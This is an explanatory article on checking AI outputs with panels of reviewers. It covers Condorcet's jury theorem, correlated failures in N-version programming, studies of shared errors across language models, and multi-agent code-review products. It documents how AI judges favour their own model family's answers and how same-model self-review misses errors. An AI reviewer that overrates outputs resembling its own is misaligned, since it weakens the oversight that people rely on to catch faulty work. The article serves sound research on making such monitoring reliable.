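# Checking AI outputs with several reviewers: agreement, recorded dissent and shared errors

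## What a panel of reviewers does and what it assumes

A review panel is a set of reviewers who each examine the same AI output, together with a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision to accept the output, reject it or investigate further. The output may be an answer to a question, a research report or a change to a program. The reviewers may be AI models, people or a mixture. Courts, exam boards and scientific journals have long used versions of this idea. It now has a practical use in AI because models write more than people have time to read. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

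A *reviewer* is any model or person that examines an output and gives a verdict on it. Researchers also use the terms judge, juror, validator and verifier. The *verdict* can be a score, but "approve" or "reject" is enough for most of what follows. A *witness* is a reviewer that examines the output separately and whose verdict and reasons are recorded. Without that record, nobody can tell afterwards whether three approvals came from three examinations or from one examination and two reviewers who agreed without checking. A *false accept* is the approval of a wrong output, and a *false reject* is the rejection of a correct one. The *aggregation rule* converts the verdicts into a decision, for example by majority vote or by requiring everyone to approve.

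A single reviewer makes random errors, missing today what it would have caught yesterday, and it also has consistent biases. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, list several biases that researchers have documented in model reviewers, including sensitivity to the order of answers, a preference for long answers and a preference for the model's own writing. They call the lone judge "a single point of statistical failure" because its biases pass uncorrected into every score. Its wrong approvals also look exactly like its right ones, so nothing in its verdict signals an error. With a second and third reviewer, some of the errors show up as disagreements, which somebody can then investigate.

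### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual mathematical reason for expecting a panel to beat one reviewer is a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two alternatives, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that each voter does better than chance. In the simplest version, all voters have the same probability of being right, and it is above one half. The theorem also assumes that the voters' errors are independent, so knowing that one voter was wrong doesn't change the probability that another was. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

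If nine reviewers are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that exactly k of them are right is C(9,k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k), where C(9,k) is the number of ways to pick k reviewers out of nine. Adding up the cases from k = 5 to k = 9 gives 0.901, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. With three such reviewers, the figure is only 78%. All nine would be wrong together about twice in 100,000 cases, which is why a unanimous approval looks so convincing.

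The equal-ability clause matters because anyone who knows which reviewer is best may do better to ask it alone than to take a majority vote. For example, if one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right 79% of the time. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), treat unequal ability as the main threat to the claim that bigger groups decide better.

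Independence is the condition that people most often misread. Two reviewers who never communicate can still lack it, because if both trust the same misleading document, their errors are correlated. According to *Independence Revisited*, a book chapter on Condorcet's theorem, a lack of direct contact between voters is neither necessary nor sufficient for the independence required for the theorem to hold.

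### A running example

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 correct and 100 wrong, and three reviewers check each one. Each reviewer approves 20% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the correct ones. If their errors are independent, all three approve a given wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so requiring unanimous approval lets through 0.8 of the 100 wrong answers on average. Requiring only two approvals lets through a wrong answer with probability 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.008 = 0.104, or 10.4 of the 100. The unanimous rule rejects a correct answer if any reviewer rejects it, which has probability 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143, or about 128 of the 900. The two-approval rule rejects a correct answer only if at least two reviewers do, which has probability 3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 6.5 of the 900.

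| Who must approve | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | Correct answers rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 20 | 45 |
| At least two of the three | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| All three | 0.8 | 128.4 |

A majority vote only halves the false accepts here. Requiring unanimity cuts them by a factor of 25 but causes many more false rejects, and that factor holds only if the reviewers' errors are independent. If all three reviewers approved the same 20 wrong answers, unanimity would let through all 20, as many as one reviewer alone.

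The theorem, in the form that suits review, requires the reviewers' verdicts to be independent *given the true answer*. This means that among correct answers, and separately among wrong ones, one reviewer's verdict carries no information about another's. The verdicts can still be related overall, and good reviewers agree most of the time. In the example, each reviewer approves 855 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, 875 in all. If their approvals were unrelated, two reviewers would both approve about 766 answers, but they both approve about 816. The extra 50 arise because both reviewers respond to whether the answer is correct, as they should.

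In practice, that means first separating the 100 wrong answers from the 900 correct ones. The first reviewer approves 20 of the wrong answers. Under independence, the second approves 20% of those 20, the same share as it approves of the other 80, so both reviewers approve the same four wrong answers. If they approved fifteen of the same wrong answers, they would be sharing mistakes, however well they did overall. The same comparison applies to rejections of the correct answers.

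Reviewers must also beat chance on wrong answers and correct answers separately. A reviewer that approved everything would be right on 90% of the 1,000 answers, but a panel of nine such reviewers would still accept every wrong one. The reviewers in the example meet this condition because they reject 80% of the wrong answers and approve 95% of the correct ones.

Even among wrong answers, some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that 50 of the wrong answers are blatant and no reviewer ever approves them, while the other 50 are plausible and each reviewer independently approves 40% of them. Each reviewer still approves 20 wrong answers. But all three now approve 50 × 0.4³ = 3.2 of them, four times the earlier figure, and a majority approves 17.6. This increase occurs because the reviewers find the same errors hard to see, even though they haven't influenced each other.

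One could repair the calculation by holding difficulty fixed as well as truth. But as Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holding more of the shared circumstances fixed makes independence more plausible while making it less plausible that reviewers beat chance in every one of those circumstances. Some wrong answers will fool most reviewers. On a case where each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine independent reviewers is right 27% of the time, so the extra reviewers make the result less accurate. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore prefer a version of the theorem in which even an enormous group remains fallible. Except in evenly balanced cases, its majority is right only as often as the facts its members share support the right answer.

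For panels of language models, the independence condition is assumed because it simplifies the mathematics. Acharya and colleagues state it as a formal assumption but note that real panels violate it, with correlations between model judges typically between 0.3 and 0.7. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that a panel of nine judges provided only about two effective votes.

### From repeated sampling to panels of models

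An early form of voting with language models used only one model. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model solve each problem 40 times, with some randomness in each attempt, and took the most frequent final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesized that sound lines of reasoning tend to lead to the same answer, while faulty ones lead to many different answers.

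That hypothesis doesn't carry over neatly to reviewing. An arithmetic problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, but an approve-or-reject verdict has only one wrong value, so two reviewers who are both mistaken necessarily agree. Also, a majority vote over forty attempts by one model removes random errors, but it usually returns the answer the model gives most often. On roughly a quarter of GSM8K that answer was wrong, and more attempts would mostly confirm it.

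The method was used for reviewing anyway. *Building Bugbot*, by the software company Cursor, describes the launch version of its code reviewer, Bugbot. That version made eight passes over each code change, shuffled the order of the changed parts each time to nudge the model into different lines of reasoning, and used a majority vote to filter the bugs the passes reported.

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Cohere tested a panel of models as graders. At the time, researchers commonly used a single large model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, to grade other models' answers. Verga and colleagues replaced it with three smaller models from different developers: Cohere's own Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In the question-answering tests, each model decided separately whether an answer matched a reference answer, and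 a vote settled the result. They claimed that such a panel agrees with human graders better than the single large model does, shows less bias towards any one model's output, and costs less than a seventh as much.

The study measured agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. On three sets of questions, the panel scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, while GPT-4 scored 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830. There was also fairly clear evidence of bias on a test of multi-step questions, where a model that graded its own answers overrated them, compared with the human grades, by more than any other judge did.

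The accuracy claim needs more care. On the third set of questions, Haiku alone scored 0.873, slightly higher than the panel it belonged to. GPT-4's low score on the first set was due in large part to its instructions. When the researchers told it not to overthink, its score rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed most of the gap. The reviewers were also given a correct answer, so their grading was close to text matching. Most panels now check outputs without a reference answer, which is harder. Verga and colleagues acknowledged that they had tried few panels and that mathematics and reasoning remained open questions.

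### Review panels in use in 2026

This kind of checking has gone furthest into everyday products in code review. GitHub offers a critic called Rubber Duck inside its command-line coding agent. When a Claude model writes the code, a GPT model can criticise the plan, the code or the tests, and the reverse pairing has been available since May 2026 (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* says the user effectively gets "two independent perspectives on the same problem". Independence in Condorcet's sense, meaning that the models' errors are statistically independent, is a hope. The same page makes the more modest claim that a different model is "less likely" to share the first one's blind spots. There is no vote, and the agent that wrote the code decides what to do with the criticism.

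On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult real programming tasks, GitHub found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. GitHub did not report a run with a second Sonnet as the critic, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from using a different model, getting a second look, or having a stronger reviewer.

GitHub's separate code review product now comes closer to a true panel. In its new top tier, eight review agents examine one change and the system combines their findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*). 송 (2026), in the Korean news report *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*, wrote that mixing models in this product raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2% at a budget of $3. The gain is useful, but about a third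 of the critical bugs were still missed.

Anthropic sells a code review system that divides the work differently. The company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that search a change for bugs in parallel, check the suspected bugs to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A human still decides whether to approve the change. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This is good evidence about false alarms, but it doesn't show how many bugs all the agents missed.

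In the Claude Code team's own process, which Anthropic published in October 2026, other agents also vote on each finding, and only the findings that survive the vote reach the programmer. The software developer paddo (2026) pointed out in a blog post, *Claude Reviewing Claude*, that every reviewer in that process is Claude. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. One developer's logs are weak evidence, and a fresh Claude reviewer might have found some of those bugs too, but 29 is a lot for code that had already passed a review.

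## Why reviewers built on similar models make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem decades before anyone used language models as reviewers. In 1978, researchers proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run, and the system uses the majority output. They hoped that the teams would make different mistakes, so that two good versions could outvote a faulty third.

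Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program, part of a simple anti-missile system, read simulated radar points, checked fifteen geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same bugs from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

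Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations, too large to plausibly be due to chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

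Similar teaching at one university didn't explain the common faults either, because all those found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Some of these faults were simple. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

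Knight and Leveson tested just one small program, and they concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

### How uneven difficulty produces shared failures

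Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, use a model to explain how programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers have no contact. They imagine a large population of programmers who could each write a version of the same program. For any input x, θ(x) is the proportion of that population whose versions fail on x, which measures how hard x is for those programmers.

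Now pick two versions at random. On input x, each fails with probability θ(x). Because the two picks are independent, both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rates, average over the inputs that occur in use, writing E for that average. One version fails with probability Eθ, and two versions fail together with probability E(θ²). The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

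P(both fail) = E(θ²) = (Eθ)² + Var θ

The first term is the value expected if failures were independent. The second term is the variance of the difficulty, which can't be negative. It is zero only if every input that occurs is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. A low failure rate is therefore no evidence of independence, which depends on how evenly the failures are spread across the inputs.

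The formula also applies to reviewers, including the earlier case of blatant and plausible errors. A more lopsided split makes the effect larger. Suppose 80 of the 100 wrong answers in the running example are easy to catch, with θ = 0.05, and the other 20 are plausible, with θ = 0.80. Each reviewer still approves 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 20% of them. But two reviewers both approve a wrong answer with probability 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.80² = 0.13, rather than the 0.04 expected if they erred independently. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of θ.

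With three reviewers, a unanimity rule now lets through about 10.3 of the 100 wrong answers instead of 0.8. A majority rule lets through 18.5, barely fewer than the 20 that one reviewer lets through. Adding reviewers makes the majority rule slightly worse, as with the hard cases under the jury theorem, and a very large panel approves all 20 plausible wrong answers. Eckhardt and Lee give a similar example of a voting system that improves up to seven versions and then deteriorates.

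Requiring unanimous approval lets fewer wrong answers through as the panel grows, but the improvement is slow. Nine such reviewers would all approve about 2.7 of the wrong answers, and the panel would also reject more correct answers than a smaller one would.

### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every version from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that come from different development methods. If the two methods have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, the same reasoning gives:

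P(both fail) = Eθ_A × Eθ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than two independent versions would. Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible in theory.

For example, the first reviewer above could be paired with one that works differently, approving only 5% of the 20 plausible answers but 23.75% of the other 80. The second reviewer also approves 20% overall, so it is no more accurate than the first. Yet the probability that both approve a wrong answer is 0.2 × 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2375 = 0.0175, less than half the 0.04 that independence would give. A model that reads a program and a test suite that runs it might complement each other in this way. Whether two language models from different companies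 do so would have to be measured.

The closest thing to a direct test is a repeat of the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each combination wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

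Changing the agent or the programming language often made no difference to the errors. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was a geometry mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

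Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible groups of three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the approach is useful with coding agents. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the failures behind the 387 average. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173. Voting is good at removing mistakes that only one program makes, but the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members were wrong on each.

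### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), is the largest study of language models on this question. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one from the AI company Hugging Face and one called HELM from Stanford University. They also built a third dataset, in which 20 models scored how well the CV matched the job description in 1,800 pairings.

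For the leaderboards, the researchers took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. This prevents accurate models from looking similar just because both are usually right. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair adds to the agreement when the other characteristics stay the same.

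| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Added by having the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by having the same base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

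Models of similar size also agreed more on the Hugging Face questions. On the CVs, the researchers compared each model's scores with human ratings and correlated those differences across models. More accurate models again made more similar errors, but the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

On HELM, choosing two highly accurate models raises the expected agreement on errors about six times as much as choosing two models from one developer. A panel made up of each company's best model may therefore be less varied than one would expect from its mix of companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

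Kim and colleagues tested whether these shared errors on multiple-choice questions carry over into reviewers' verdicts. They used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own developer.

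Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came closer to real review. They first defined a measure of similarity called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. Language models assign a probability to each possible answer, and CAPA uses those probabilities instead of only the top choice. For two models, the observed agreement on a question is the probability that they would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Averaging this over all questions gives c_obs:

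c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o), summing over the options o

Like Cohen's kappa, CAPA then corrects for chance, which here means the agreement expected of two unrelated models of the same accuracy. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and let m be the average over questions of 1/(number of options − 1). Then:

c_exp = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × m

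CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A score of 0 means the models agree as much as unrelated models with the same accuracies would, and 1 is the maximum. For instance, if two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.8, CAPA is about 0.42.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without seeing a reference answer. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it. This is partly legitimate, since more accurate models may resemble a good judge and also deserve higher marks. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B,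 a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

They also grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores, in line with the trend Kim and colleagues found.

### Results from 2026

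Later studies have mostly found the same overlap, though they disagree about how much a change of model family helps. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote often didn't select it. Weak models, as well as shared errors, may have lowered the panel's score. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found strongly correlated errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

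A smaller study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), gives less support. It compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. It accounted for the possibility that models prefer certain answer positions, which would make them agree regardless of the question. The reported excess of shared wrong answers was not statistically significant, but there were only twelve such answers, so the result is weak evidence either way.

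The most useful of the new studies separates how often reviewers are wrong from how much their errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the proportion of false claims that both accept is:

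p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

This agrees with Eckhardt and Lee's formula. In the example with plausible and easy answers, both rates are 0.2 and ρ is 0.5625, so the total is 0.04 + 0.5625 × 0.16 = 0.13, as before.

The researchers read most of the verdicts with *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

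The gain is so small because, under the formula, lowering the correlation prevents few joint approvals. If two reviewers each approve 20% of wrong answers, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint approvals from about 9.8 to 8.2 per 100 wrong answers. A new reviewer that is only slightly less accurate can cancel that improvement. This is evidence against the common advice to mix model families without checking their accuracy. However, these were open-weight models with their reasoning switched off, and pairs of current commercial models may behave differently.

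### What causes the overlap

These results could have several causes. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a misconception that is common online can reach every model. They also refine their models in similar ways after the initial training. Some models share an architecture or even a base model. Some questions are hard for everyone, and others have ambiguous wording or an incorrect answer key.

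Faulty answer keys probably explain only a small part of the shared errors. If a key is wrong, two models that give the same correct answer are both marked wrong. This would happen most often among accurate models, which make few real errors, so it could exaggerate how much shared errors increase with accuracy. But Gorbett and colleagues found an output error correlation of 0.28 on Geometry of Truth, a curated set of statements with almost no labelling mistakes, compared with 0.24 on their noisiest dataset. In both software experiments, the researchers also examined the code and found real bugs.

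Some shared faults may come from an ambiguous specification. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults in their experiment did, because an earlier project had debugged the specification. But Ron and colleagues found a case in the 2026 repeat. The specification could be read as allowing two ways to compute an angle, and some programs disagreed with the reference program only on borderline inputs. This was a minor source of failures compared with the geometry mistake about circles.

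Kim and colleagues found that a shared base architecture added 7.6 points of agreement, more than a shared developer did. That figure may partly reflect shared training, because many entries on the Hugging Face leaderboard are models that users made by adapting somebody else's. Two entries with the same architecture may therefore have inherited the same training, and the regression can't separate the two effects. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues, which included Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

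Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rose more strongly with capability among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. This is some evidence that post-training contributes to the similarity. Overlapping training data may also contribute, but none of these studies changed a model's data while keeping everything else the same. Goel and colleagues say that proving causation would require making models less similar without making them less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

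### Whether difficulty explains everything

These measurements could reflect the difficulty of the questions more than shared training. If most models fail on the same hard questions, Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts that they will fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent. Knight and Leveson's students shared no base model, and their programs still failed together about ten times as often as independence predicts.

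The sceptic is right that the usual measures can't rule this out. The two reviewers in the earlier example share nothing except that both find the same 20 answers plausible, yet their CAPA score on the wrong answers would be 0.56. CAPA corrects for each model's average accuracy, but not for differences in difficulty between questions. It also assumes that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so it doesn't allow for wrong options that are especially tempting.

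*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for tempting wrong options by using the other models as a baseline. It estimates how often two of those models would give the same wrong answer to a question, and uses this to calculate the agreement expected of the pair under study. Researchers can also control for difficulty directly, as Kohli did with the panel of nine judges, or test whether models agree on random strings, where question difficulty can't explain the agreement.

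But difficulty that affects all models equally can't explain why some pairs share more errors than others on the same set of questions. Kim and colleagues found that pairs from the same developer agreed more on their errors than other pairs did, even after accounting for accuracy. Hard questions alone are also unlikely to explain the near-perfect match between the Google and Writer models, which is far above the average of 60%. Gorbett and colleagues similarly found more correlated errors within families than between them. The difference remained when they excluded families with only one model, but it was no longer statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size.

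The trend with accuracy is more vulnerable to the objection. Two strong models are both wrong on only a few questions, and those questions probably have the most tempting wrong answers. The models might agree more only because the comparison leaves out easier questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct, so better models may be more likely to choose them. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, which is some evidence against the objection, but they describe that analysis as preliminary.

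Difficulty and shared training are overlapping explanations for shared errors, because shared training can make a question difficult. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the difficulty θ(x) depends on the population as well as on the item. A question can be hard for language models because they all learned the same misconception, but easy for a specialist who knows better.

Two reviewers in the example both approve 13 of the 100 wrong answers whatever the cause of the overlap, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. If the overlap came mostly from habits peculiar to one family, a reviewer from another family would remove most of it. In the comparisons by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families removed only about 10% to 30% of the error correlation, depending on the probe and on which models they included. The rest could come from training that all the families share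 or from the items themselves, and in either case adding another language model is unlikely to remove much of it.

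## Choosing reviewers and deciding what each may see

A reviewer can repeat a mistake because of its training, but also because it read the reasoning that led to the output or saw that another reviewer had already approved it. Anyone setting up a panel therefore has to choose the models, write their instructions, and decide which evidence and tools to give them and what to hide from them.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes four ways in which a reviewer can be independent:

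- Context independence: the reviewer hasn't seen the conversation that produced the output.
- Temporal independence: the reviewer has no memory of earlier review rounds on the same output.
- Structural independence: the reviewer doesn't work in a role subordinate to the producer, where it might defer.
- Model independence: the reviewer is a different model from the one that produced the output.

Song treats withholding the original request, so that the reviewer sees only the output, as a separate choice. These all describe how someone sets up a review, and none of them guarantees independence in Condorcet's sense.

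### What a second model adds

Song tested these set-ups on 30 artifacts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a false statement, a contradiction or a missing function, for 150 in all. Each of the ten review conditions had 90 sessions, for a total of 900. Claude reviewed in four conditions, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed in the other six. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

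The table gives each condition's F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors that the reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

| Reviewer | F1 with the original request (%) | F1 with the artifact only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0 | 27.0 |
| Claude in a new session | 23.8 | 28.6 |
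| Claude in the original conversation | 27.1 | not tested |
| Claude in the original conversation, second review | 21.7 | not tested |

Song compared every other condition against a baseline in which Claude reviewed the artifact in a new session and saw nothing else. Only the second review in the original conversation differed significantly from this baseline, and it was worse. Asking the same model to review again in the same conversation is therefore a poor way to get a second opinion. The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

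One new-session Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%), a difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22). But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 artifacts without a failed session, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, because it was a different model, or both. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

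A pair counts as catching an error if at least one reviewer found it, so the result applies to panels where a single objection is enough to stop an output. More objections also mean more false alarms. In some of these, the outside models claimed that a real tool or feature didn't exist, perhaps because their training data didn't cover it.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the size of the gain. Song is the study's only author and reused Claude reviews from Song's earlier work. After an audit, Song excluded 14 failed calls, as well as one whole run of Claude reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. No raw output survives for the remaining Claude reviews. The headline comparison comes from only the first of three runs. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between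 30.0% and 42.7%. The matching program looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted what Claude found.

In a broader study, *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models solve problems in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and had models check one another's solutions. They measured *verifier gain*, which is the share of approved answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the running example, one reviewer approves 855 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so 97.7% of the approved answers are correct, compared with 90% of all answers. Its verifier gain is 7.7 percentage points.

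Gains were largest when the reviewer came from a different model family than the solver, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. The more a reviewer's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it approved. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that such models already check their work while solving, and report signs of this in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models but only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

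### Reviewers that favour their own family

A reviewer from the same model family as the producer may also favour the producer's answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared all six possible pairs of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge compared answers it had written itself.

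A simple way to measure the bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. Support is the average share of comparisons that a family's answers win, with a tie counting as half a win. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other families' answers 0.460 on average, a gap of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501. By this measure, Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair.

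But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest, so this comparison mixes bias with quality. The corrected estimator compares different judges' scores for the same answers. Qwen's answers received 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the other three. Yi's answers received 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the other three. The bias is 0.076 in both cases.

The algebra shows why the correction works. Let P(j, c) be the support that judge family j gives to answers from family c:

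P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is the general strength of family c's answers, and γ_jc is any extra support that judge j gives them. Both terms average zero across the four families. For a family f, the obvious comparison equals 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff). The corrected comparison removes the general strength of the family's answers, leaving 4/3 × γ_ff.

With the corrected estimator, all four families favoured their own, by an average of 6.7 points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Controlling for human judgments of quality didn't reduce the effect. Familiarity may partly explain it, since the judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity causes the bias.

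The bias can change results. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a panel balanced across the four families. These were older open models answering open-ended questions, so the size of the effect may differ for current commercial models and for answers that a reviewer can check.

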